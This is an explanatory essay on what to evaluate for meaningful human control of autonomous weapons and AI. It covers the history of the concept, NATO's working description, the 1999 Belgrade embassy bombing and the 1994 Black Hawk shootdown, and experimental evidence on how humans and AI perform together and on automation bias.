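# What to Evaluate for Meaningful Human Control: the AI System or the Human and Machine Together

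## What is meaningful human control, and what could be evaluated for it?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep real influence over what autonomous systems do, especially machines that use force. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into use in 2013 while arguing with the UK government about drones, and by the end of that year diplomats had heard it at a United Nations meeting on weapons. Researchers have since applied the idea well beyond weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats it as a principle for all artificial intelligence, and the transport researcher Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, applies it to autonomous systems that nobody is operating directly.

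Agreement on the principle is fairly wide. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) recorded that a significant number of states had accepted the need to keep some human judgement and control as weapons gain autonomy. How to establish that a particular weapon, car or hospital system is under such control remains unsettled. An inspector could examine the software, the finished machine, the crew using it, one occasion of its use or the institution that bought it.

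### Autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. The usual example is the self-driving car, which acts on feedback from its sensors in surroundings that nobody has arranged for it. The debate about autonomous weapons centres on what the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the "critical functions". UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists these as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A weapon can be autonomous in these functions without being autonomous in its others.

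Some weapons have for years struck targets that no person individually selected. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes one, the sensor-fused shell. A commander chooses a target area shortly before launch. Once over the area, the shell searches for anything that matches a programmed pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also fit the pattern. People still decide what pattern counts as a target, where the shell may search, and for how long. The phrase "meaningful human control" came to frame disputes about whether such earlier decisions amount to control over the strike.

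### How the phrase entered the UN talks

People spoke of "human control" over weapons before the group Article 36 added the word "meaningful". UNIDIR points to a 2010 statement by experts meeting in Berlin and a 2012 US Department of Defense directive as earlier uses. The group shares its name with the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review new weapons. UNIDIR credits the group with coining "meaningful human control", and Article 36 (2016) claims credit for the longer phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

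The earliest Article 36 paper to use the phrase is *Killer Robots*, a commentary on British policy posted on the group's website on 19 April 2013. In March 2013 a minister had promised parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 replied that a bare promise of human control excludes almost nothing, since somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. It therefore listed minimum requirements: the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess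 the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase reached the UN seven months later, on 14 November 2013, when Article 36 (2013) urged the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, to work out a definition of meaningful human control over individual attacks. At the same meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) applied the phrase to "targeting and kill decisions" instead. The first multilateral discussions devoted to lethal autonomous weapons followed in May 2014 (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014, *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*). UNIDIR reports that many states there welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work. By November 2017 a formal Group of Governmental Experts had taken over the subject.

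Article 36 based its call for "meaningful" human control on two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. They also would not say that a person who presses a fire button each time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, has control in any substantial sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to reach some threshold. The group acknowledged that "meaningful" indicates the need for a threshold but doesn't set one. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have left the threshold equally undefined, but the group preferred a word that suggested human meaning over administrative procedure. The button-presser's role is now called nominal human control, which means that a person has a role on paper but too little time, knowledge or power to make a difference.

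UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were already using "meaningful human control" without its original ending, "over individual attacks", and that some of them meant control over the weapon system while others meant control over its critical functions. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch, 2016) uses the second meaning, defining the term as control over the selection and engagement of targets. The difference matters because evaluators cannot know what to examine unless they know what humans are supposed to control.

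### The NATO working description, clause by clause

Engineers needed something more definite than a placeholder, and many now use a description from HFM-330, a task group of the Human Factors and Medicine panel in NATO's research organisation. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the UK defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, set out this description while the group's final report was still in draft. NATO released the report on 14 January 2026, according to *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, an article in the trade outlet GovConExec (2026). Van Diggelen (2019) had already used the identical sentence in *Meaningful Human Control*, a set of slides for a NATO seminar, attributing it to an earlier exploratory team.

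People have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence AI-based systems, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not want, now or later.

In the phrase "humans have the ability", "humans" is plural and names no role, so it can include people besides the operator. Van Diggelen's slides also count policy-making, training, interface design and organisational design as ways of exerting influence, so the relevant people may include some who never see the machine in use. "Ability" refers to what people could do, whether or not they do it. An operator who watches a system for a whole shift without touching it may therefore have full control, but observing only that shift would give little evidence of whether they did.

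"To make informed choices" also describes the person. The person needs real alternatives to choose from. Being informed requires an understanding of the surroundings and the machine's current state, and some ability to predict what the machine will do next. The person holds this knowledge, but gets much of it from the machine's displays and the rest from training and briefings.

The phrase "in sufficient time" concerns the situation, because how much time is sufficient depends on how fast events move. Van Diggelen's slides allow anything from a few seconds to several hours or days. The longer periods cover choices that people make in advance. Boardman and McNeish explain that these are sometimes the only choices available, because an enemy may jam communications or a system defending a fixed point against incoming fire may have to react faster than a person can. People must then exercise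 control by setting limits beforehand on where the system operates, for how long, and what it may do.

"To influence AI-based systems" describes the machine, which must have functions that let a person change its behaviour, either live or ahead of time. Influence is weaker than command. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) reports that NATO divides these systems into three types. The first type follows instructions that people programmed, as guided torpedoes and planning software do, and typically behaves deterministically. The second learns from past data and then handles new cases, for example in recognising objects on camera. The third uses models of its social environment to cope with an open world, which makes it less predictable and harder to control.

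The last clause, on wanted and unwanted effects "on the environment", returns to the situation. Control is visible in what happens in the world, such as whether a ship is sunk or spared, and the reference to future effects extends the period beyond the moment anyone acts. Here the description is less complete than Article 36's demand, because it doesn't specify whose wishes count and omits accountability, which Article 36 made a requirement in 2013 and again in 2016. A commander who wanted an unlawful result and obtained it would satisfy every clause. Boardman and McNeish repeat an earlier distinction between meaningful control, which serves ethical and legal duties, and effective control, which serves performance. Read literally, the description fits effective control at least as well as meaningful control.

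In the fire-button case, the person at the button may have time and can certainly influence the weapon, but is not informed, so the case does not count as meaningful human control under the description. The description does not specify how much information would have been enough. The NATO work addresses that question with six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree.

### Verification, validation and certification

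Verification, validation and certification are engineering terms that recur in discussions of testing, and a child's car seat illustrates all three. Verification is the check that a product meets its specification. The specification for a car seat might require the harness to hold a dummy of a given weight in a crash at a given speed, which engineers verify by running the crash and measuring the result. Validation is the check that the product serves its intended use, which for the seat is protecting children in family cars. A seat could pass the crash test and still fail validation if most parents thread the belt through the wrong slot. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that the product meets a standard for a stated use, such as carrying children within a certain range of heights. The seat's certificate would not cover a taller child or use in a boat.

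Human control is harder to write into a specification than the strength of a harness. HFM-330 made a start with sample requirements, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. One would require a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the machine, predict what the machine will do, decide, and act. The brackets mark a blank that each project has to fill with its own measurable figure before the requirement can be verified. Verification would then check that the system gives the person that much time, and validation would check that people in the intended use can actually control the system within it.

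### Five things an evaluator could examine

The object of evaluation is the thing that a test, review or certificate is about. For the car seat, it could be the buckle, the whole seat, the seat as a parent has fitted it in a particular car, one journey, or the manufacturer's way of designing seats and handling complaints. The options for autonomous systems are roughly parallel. One is the joint system, which is the human operators and the machine they use, treated as one unit. A scenario is a specified task, environment, time limit and set of people for which the system is used.

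| Object of evaluation | What the evaluator examines | What a "pass" would assert |
|---|---|---|
| AI component | One piece of software, such as a classifier that picks out vehicles in images | The component performs its function within a stated error rate on stated kinds of data |
| Complete machine | Sensors, software, controls, and the weapon or vehicle itself | The machine behaves predictably within stated limits, and a person has working means to understand, restrict and stop it |
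| Joint system in a scenario | Trained operators using the machine on a specified task | These people, with this machine, can make informed choices in time to change the outcome in this scenario |
| Single attack | One use of force, with its target, place, period and available information | The people who decided on this attack knew enough to judge it, and could have called it off |
| Organisation over the system's whole life | Design, purchase, testing, training, rules of use, command, review and retirement | The organisation creates and maintains the conditions for control, notices when control is lost, and can name who answers for it |

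It isn't always clear what each of these objects includes. A "complete machine", for example, may consist of physically separate parts. Article 36's 2017 paper describes an armed drone under direct human control that someone reconfigures to take its targeting instructions from a separate computer. The aircraft is the same, but the group says reviewers should then examine the wider system as a whole. It also wants them to review the system again after changes to sensors or software, since a software change can alter how people exercise control.

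The limits of an attack are also uncertain. In the law of war, an attack is the unit of action on which people must make certain legal judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Article 36 accepts in its 2016 paper that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects. But it insists on some boundary in space, time or concept, because otherwise a commander could approve a large operation on its broad expected results while individual actions within it broke the law. The group is particularly worried that autonomous weapons will encourage states to call ever larger and longer operations a single attack. Passing an evaluation of human control over "this attack" would then establish much less than it appears to.

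The organisation is the broadest object of evaluation and the hardest to observe as a whole. The *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency across the AI lifecycle* divides a military system's life into nine stages. They start before development and continue through procurement, testing, training, political and strategic decisions, and command in the field, until the armed force reviews the system and then reuses or retires it. Different people are in charge at different stages, and some of them will have left their posts long before anyone uses the system.

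## Why evaluate the human and the machine together?

In 2019 Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wanted people to certify targets and weapons, but by 2021 she wanted certification of the human and the machine together. The two military accidents she discussed in 2019 support her later position better. Her main reason for keeping people involved, that machines cannot grasp context, has become less convincing. A different argument that assumes nothing about how capable machines are leads to much the same conclusion.

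### Certifying the target and the weapon

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion article for the magazine Technology and Society, Cummings (2019) called meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". The phrase could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can still abort. She doubted that launching from that distance was meaningful control. Someone watching a camera feed has to absorb a great deal in a few seconds under stress, which people do badly. Even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react, which is why some defensive systems already fire without waiting for a person to act.

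She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead, in two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker acting on legal advice determines before the attack that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. In the design layer, the weapon's makers and the armed force buying it must prove by testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She also wanted to end American weapons makers' indemnity for battlefield accidents.

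One existing weapon, the Tomahawk cruise missile, met Cummings's standard. It can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike within metres of its aim point, using stored maps of the terrain and no machine learning. She judged it better at hitting a well-mapped building than a pilot, who is busy and may be tired. She thought no autonomous weapon came close to meeting her standard against targets that move or appear without warning.

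Of the five possible objects of evaluation, the strategic layer roughly matches the "single attack" and the design layer matches the "complete machine". The "human" in "human certification" is the person who issues the certificate. Nobody examines the operators, and a weapon like the Tomahawk may have no operator at the moment of the strike. The design layer includes people only as the benchmark that the weapon has to beat.

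### The embassy and the helicopters

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Cummings uses the bombing as her example of low uncertainty because the intended target was a fixed building and the planners had time. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained how the bombing happened in his statement to a congressional committee, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

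The CIA wanted to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. It had a street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer worked from three maps, none of which showed the headquarters, and used a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position. The building he chose was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the right one. Reviewers then looked for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near it, but every database they used still placed the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Another check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what an analyst had entered in a database, which CIA director George Tenet called a circular process. The CIA held three meetings on the target, and nobody at them questioned how the officer had found the location.

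One other intelligence officer did have doubts. He had come across the target by chance and remembered that the headquarters was a block away. Three days before the strike he telephoned the task force in Naples. He then found support for his suspicion but left for a training course before he could pass it on. He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the strike was planned for that night, but the aircraft was already on its way. He raised his concern again, but the people in Naples understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target.

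An accurate certificate for the bombs would not have prevented the mistake. But the strategic layer, where Cummings locates the most meaningful human control, also failed. The people choosing the target had about three weeks and were not under fire, and several offices reviewed their work. Cummings concedes that mistakes happen at this stage, but says the line of accountability is clear. It was less clear to Tenet, who accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence but told the committee that no single organisation or individual had caused the mistake.

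The error came from the combination of the analysts and their databases. The databases catalogued targets and contained little about buildings that nobody meant to hit. When the analysts found no embassy in the records, they took this as evidence that no embassy was there. An evaluator might have caught this by testing the same staff, with their databases, on a practice target near a recently moved embassy. Testing the staff or the databases alone would have been less likely to expose it.

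In the other accident, on 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings uses it as her example of high uncertainty. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, reviewed the military's investigations and described the events in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots tried and failed to identify the helicopters electronically, and twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, whose crew did not tell them about the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews heard none of this because they were on a different radio frequency. Each fighter pilot then made one pass, at a speed and distance that made the helicopters' markings hard to see.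 The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not identify them and did not say so.

Most of the equipment worked. The fighters' radar found the helicopters, the AWACS had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft nearby, and the missiles hit what the pilots aimed at. The electronic identification equipment may be an exception, since a later Air Force analysis could not establish why the pilots received no reply. According to GAO, a command element aboard the AWACS also had the authority to stop the fighters. The information and authority that could have saved the helicopters were both aboard the AWACS, but the F-15 pilots received neither the information nor an order to stop.

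Cummings puts much of the blame on time pressure, but officials of the operation told GAO that the helicopters threatened nobody, the pilots had no need to hurry, and the standing orders existed partly to slow such encounters down. They described poor discipline among F-15 pilots, and one official thought that rivalry with F-16 pilots may have encouraged a rush to shoot. Within a day, commanders had changed the crews' information and instructions, but not the aircraft. They added helicopter flight times to the daily flight orders, changed the rules of engagement and defined the AWACS crew's duties more closely.

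The shootdown also complicates the comparison between a weapon and "a human". The pilots were using radar, an electronic interrogator and a distant control aircraft, so their error reflects how the people and equipment performed together. Showing that an autonomous weapon outperforms people first requires measuring how people perform with the equipment they use. The 2019 proposal therefore requires a joint evaluation, at least to provide the benchmark.

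### "Good enough" for a context of use

Christopher Miller reports that Cummings, in a keynote to a 2021 NATO workshop, proposed certifying the human and the machine together as "good enough" for a particular context of use. The workshop also called for certifying human-machine teams.

This makes the operators part of what is evaluated. A certificate might cover lookouts with a stated amount of training, using a stated display, at a base with a stated amount of traffic, but not an untrained lookout using the same display. The benchmark also changes from outperforming people to meeting a minimum standard, which somebody still has to set.

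The Black Hawk case fits this proposal well, provided that the evaluators include the AWACS crew. The embassy bombing fits only if they evaluate the analysts whose choices mattered and the databases those analysts used. Certifying the bomber and its crew would not have revealed the error, because the crew struck the coordinates they were given, and those coordinates were wrong.

A workshop report from ARLIS (2024), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, concludes that getting the most from human-machine teams requires changes in how the US Defense Department tests, certifies, develops and buys the technology. This is weaker than a call to evaluate the human and machine together, because the department could make such changes and still certify only the technology.

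### Can machines grasp context?

In 2019 Cummings wanted people to keep identifying moving and unexpected targets because computer vision was so unreliable. She illustrated the problem with a deep-learning program's attempts to label a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in ordinary and unusual poses. A bus on its side is rare on the road, but she pointed out that such sights are typical of a battlefield. The US military had spent more than 20 years developing automatic target recognition, which still produced many false alarms. She qualified her position with "for now" and called it premature to say that machines would never be able to do the job.

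Her evidence is now out of date. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them involving images. To make the test hard for machines, the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people, working with pen and paper on the original version of each question, scored 90.8%. Even that figure overstates human performance, because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three in four people solved.

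The models look less reliable when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. If Astra's errors had been random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have produced 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did better because its errors were concentrated on particular questions.

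Testers can find a repeated error if they happen to try the right question, but they will have trouble predicting it from similar questions. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a family of four variants, it usually did so on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Cummings complained in 2019 that engineers could not predict when a vision program would misidentify something, and this part of her argument has held up better than the part based on pictures of a bus.

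Vision also remains the weak point. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Extra reasoning did little to help with this. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 points on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that ordinary people solve reliably. Questions about coffee mugs and neon signs are also very different from battlefield conditions, where an enemy is trying to deceive the camera.

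Recognising an object is only part of grasping its context. A program may recognise a school bus in any position and still fail to detect whether it carries children or soldiers. The closest parallel in the exam is a group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail that had changed.

Cummings's own two cases don't show people to be reliably better at this. The target analysts did not know that the embassy had moved, and the fighter pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were nearby, though colleagues of both groups had that information. Sharper eyesight would not have helped the analysts, and a machine with access to the AWACS data might have spared the helicopters. The premise that machines cannot grasp context is therefore too sweeping. Recent evidence supports the narrower claim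 that they still make odd and hard-to-predict visual mistakes.

### What happens to the argument as machines improve

People and models tend to fail at different things. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had the most trouble with tasks such as counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Pairing a person with a machine could therefore be useful even where the machine is more accurate.

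How accurate a person and a machine are together depends on what they do when they disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine is wrong in 4% of cases and the person in 9%, and never in the same case. If the person always defers to the machine, the pair is wrong in 4% of cases. If the person always overrules it, the pair is wrong in 9%. If they settled every disagreement correctly, they would never be wrong. The individual error rates are the same in all three situations, so an evaluator who has only those rates cannot tell how the pair will perform.

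This is a reason to test the pair while a person takes part in the decision, but not a reason to keep the person there. As the machine's error rate falls, a human veto has fewer mistakes to correct and more opportunities to introduce them. Cummings argued in 2019 that if autonomous targeting proved superior to people in changing conditions, there would be an obligation to use it. If performance is all that matters, the case for a joint certificate could disappear once the operator is no longer needed.

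### Control as a relation

However, a machine's good performance is not evidence that people control it. If a machine never made a mistake, people would have an excellent reason to trust it. But if nobody could understand, restrict or stop it, it would fail NATO's working description of meaningful human control, because nobody could make an informed choice in time to influence it.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO, compares a ban on weapons outside human control with the ban on chemical weapons. An inspector can detect a forbidden substance in a shell, but it is much harder to detect whether a weapon is under human control, because control is "a relational property between humans, technology, and context".

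Audibility is the same kind of relation. Measuring a station loudspeaker's output alone cannot show whether passengers can hear the announcements, because that also depends on their hearing and on whether a train is going past. A better loudspeaker may still help them hear.

Meaningful human control can depend on the human, the machine or the context in which they work. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the role of context with Goalkeeper, a naval gun system for shooting down missiles. It can fire autonomously, but its users restrict that mode to open water and fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. In a crowded harbour, the same crew using the same gun would find targets harder to identify, and debris could do more harm. To illustrate the human part, they describe a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult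 traffic. Even a competent driver with a working steering wheel has no time to understand the situation, and may be blamed for a fault in the design.

The TNO group also had eight soldiers work with simulated robots in virtual reality. The soldiers reported feeling less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and people can be wrong about how much control they have. But the effect they described came from the situation, and inspecting the robot would not have revealed it.

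The relational argument is limited because a single part can rule out control, even though no single part can establish it. For example, a machine may offer no means of restricting or stopping it. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose specifying the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably, but they accept that no such conditions exist for some harmful and unpredictable systems. Inspecting the machine alone would be enough to reject such a system.

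The relation alone also doesn't mean that the parts have to be tested together. An acoustic engineer who has measured the loudspeaker, the station and the passengers' hearing can calculate whether people will hear an announcement, because acoustics explains how the three combine. Evaluators could likewise test people and machines separately if they had an equally good theory of how a given operator will behave with a given machine. Experiments on human oversight can help determine whether they do.

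*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) raises a more basic objection to meaningful human control, which it defines as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. It argues that such control conflicts with autonomy, in both machines and human subordinates, and proposes replacing it with "command". The objection has some force against that definition, which leaves little room for limits that people set in advance. But command is also a relation, so an inspector could not establish that it exists by examining only the unit being commanded.

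The NATO task group behind the working description similarly concluded that meaningful human control belongs to a complex system of people and technology and is not a simple attribute, according to Nordic Defence Sector. But there is not yet an agreed way to measure it. The summary of a later symposium, published by NATO STO, the alliance's research organisation, still called for robust metrics.

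### Two lookouts at one base

In a NATO scenario about defending a base, a machine estimates the probability that an approaching vehicle is a threat. Above 70%, it engages the vehicle without asking anyone. Between 5% and 70%, it prompts a human lookout, who decides.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the machine sends 1,000 prompts, 20 about hostile vehicles and 980 about civilian ones. Lookouts A and B each confirm 90% of the hostile vehicles as threats, but A also confirms 85% of the civilian ones, while B confirms 2%. The machine engages whatever the lookout confirms.

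| Who decides on the 1,000 prompts | Hostile vehicles engaged, of 20 | Civilian vehicles engaged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout A | 18 | 833 |
| Lookout B | 18 | about 20 |
| Nobody: the machine engages every prompted vehicle | 20 | 980 |

The machine has the same sensors, software and thresholds in every row, so any certificate for the machine alone would be the same. Yet A's shift ends with 833 wrongful engagements and B's with about 20. Testing the lookouts only on how many attackers they catch would not reveal this difference either, because both catch 90%.

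A's confirmation barely changes the odds that a prompted vehicle is hostile. They are 1 to 49 before anyone looks and about 1 to 46 after A confirms it. After B confirms it, they are close to even. A is part of the procedure and could prevent all of those 833 engagements, but A's answer carries almost no information about the vehicle. Nominal human control could look like this in the records of a system that formally requires human approval.

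A test of the machine alone could reveal one problem in the invented figures, which is that the machine overrates threats. If its probabilities were accurate, at least 5% of the vehicles in the middle band, or 50 in 1,000, would be hostile, but only 20 are. The machine's makers ought to correct that. But even with 50 hostile vehicles and 950 civilian ones, A would wrongly confirm about 808 and B 19, so correcting the machine's estimates would barely change the gap between the lookouts.

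A and B could be the same lookout under different conditions, such as having a clear picture and a minute to decide, or a blurred picture and four seconds at the end of a night shift. The machine's settings can also change how the lookout performs. If a commander raises the upper threshold from 70% to 90%, fewer vehicles face engagement without human approval, which looks like more human control. But the lookout also gets more prompts and has less time for each, so a lookout who performed like B at the old setting may perform like A at the new one.

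## What happens when people and machines that were tested separately work together?

Hundreds of published experiments on people working with AI suggest that testing the person and the machine separately only partly predicts how they will perform together. People usually do better with AI than without it, but it is much harder to predict whether the pair will do as well as the machine alone. In at least one large study, the pair's performance was far from what the separate tests predicted.

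### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

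They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever partner was better alone. If only performance mattered, it would have been better on average to use the stronger partner alone.

In decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, the pair did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did better by 0.19, although this result rests on 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The decision-task result is more relevant to weapons, because approving or rejecting a target is a decision task.

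Which partner was stronger mattered even more. The pair beat its stronger member by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and her colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The last column below is a calculation of how well each pair could have done if the person had picked the right answer whenever either partner had it, assuming that their errors were independent.

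| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | about 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | about 88% |

A certificate for the AI would show 73% for both tasks, yet the pair scored 21 points higher on birds than on hotel reviews. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If they are right, improving the machine will increase the number of pairs in which the person's involvement lowers performance.

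The averages are a poor guide to any particular system. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and the characteristics the researchers examined accounted for only some of the variation. Nearly all the experiments also used the same arrangement, in which the AI gave its output and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

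### Newer models

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone.

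The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no measurable difference, but in the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the AI explained its output showed larger gains over people working alone. Experiments that divided the work between person and machine also had better results. The researchers treat both findings as leads for further study because the experiments differed in many other ways. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

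*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that evaluators should ask whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it. This is a reasonable test where the law requires a doctor to decide. But human-AI pairs pass it easily on average, and without also testing the AI alone, evaluators can't tell whether the doctor is making the AI's results worse.

Some pairs do better together even when the average result is a loss. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone got 55.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either did alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

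Riedl and Weidmann then used a statistical method from exam research to estimate each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI. The two were related, but at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI could not be predicted from their ability to work alone. Ranking operators by testing them without the machine would therefore put some of them in the wrong order. However, people who worked well with the AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to work well with it on questions it could not. If this holds in other settings, evaluators need to test the pair, but can use a sample of tasks.

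The gains may also depend on being able to talk to the machine. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to another dataset, in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The lookout in NATO's base-defence scenario gets a prompt and has to decide, which is closer to this situation than to a conversation.

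The widest gap between separate and joint test results comes from a medical study. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to suggest what the condition might be and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three AI models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, named a relevant condition significantly more often than the people using AI.

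Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to find where the loss occurred. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole description, but only 65.7% of the time when a participant described the problem. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers.

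Two common substitutes for testing with people also failed to predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. Results from conversations in which another AI played the patient were only weakly related to real users' results. The models are now old and the participants were not actually ill, so the gap may be smaller for current systems in real use, but an evaluator could not have detected it from the models' scores alone.

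People can also give a good machine too little weight. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, yet giving them its results did not improve their performance on average. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, calls this "automation neglect", according to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. *AI Consilium* (2026), however, summarises two randomised trials in which doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, though not clearly better than the AI alone.

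### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people either to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Most of the recent experiments discussed here concern wrong advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft whose features were partly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

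People changed their answers 23% of the time. The predicted rate of following the AI rose from 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

The experiment is weaker evidence of poor oversight than its size suggests. Its main measure is how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer is reasonable when an adviser seems to know more. These participants had good reason to doubt themselves, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds and would have averaged 2.5 by guessing.

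Experiments with professionals measure errors more directly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers got 79.7% of their ratings right when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

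Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested whether doctors could check an AI's answers when it cited its sources (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). On each of 16 questions, 46 doctors working in dermatology gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

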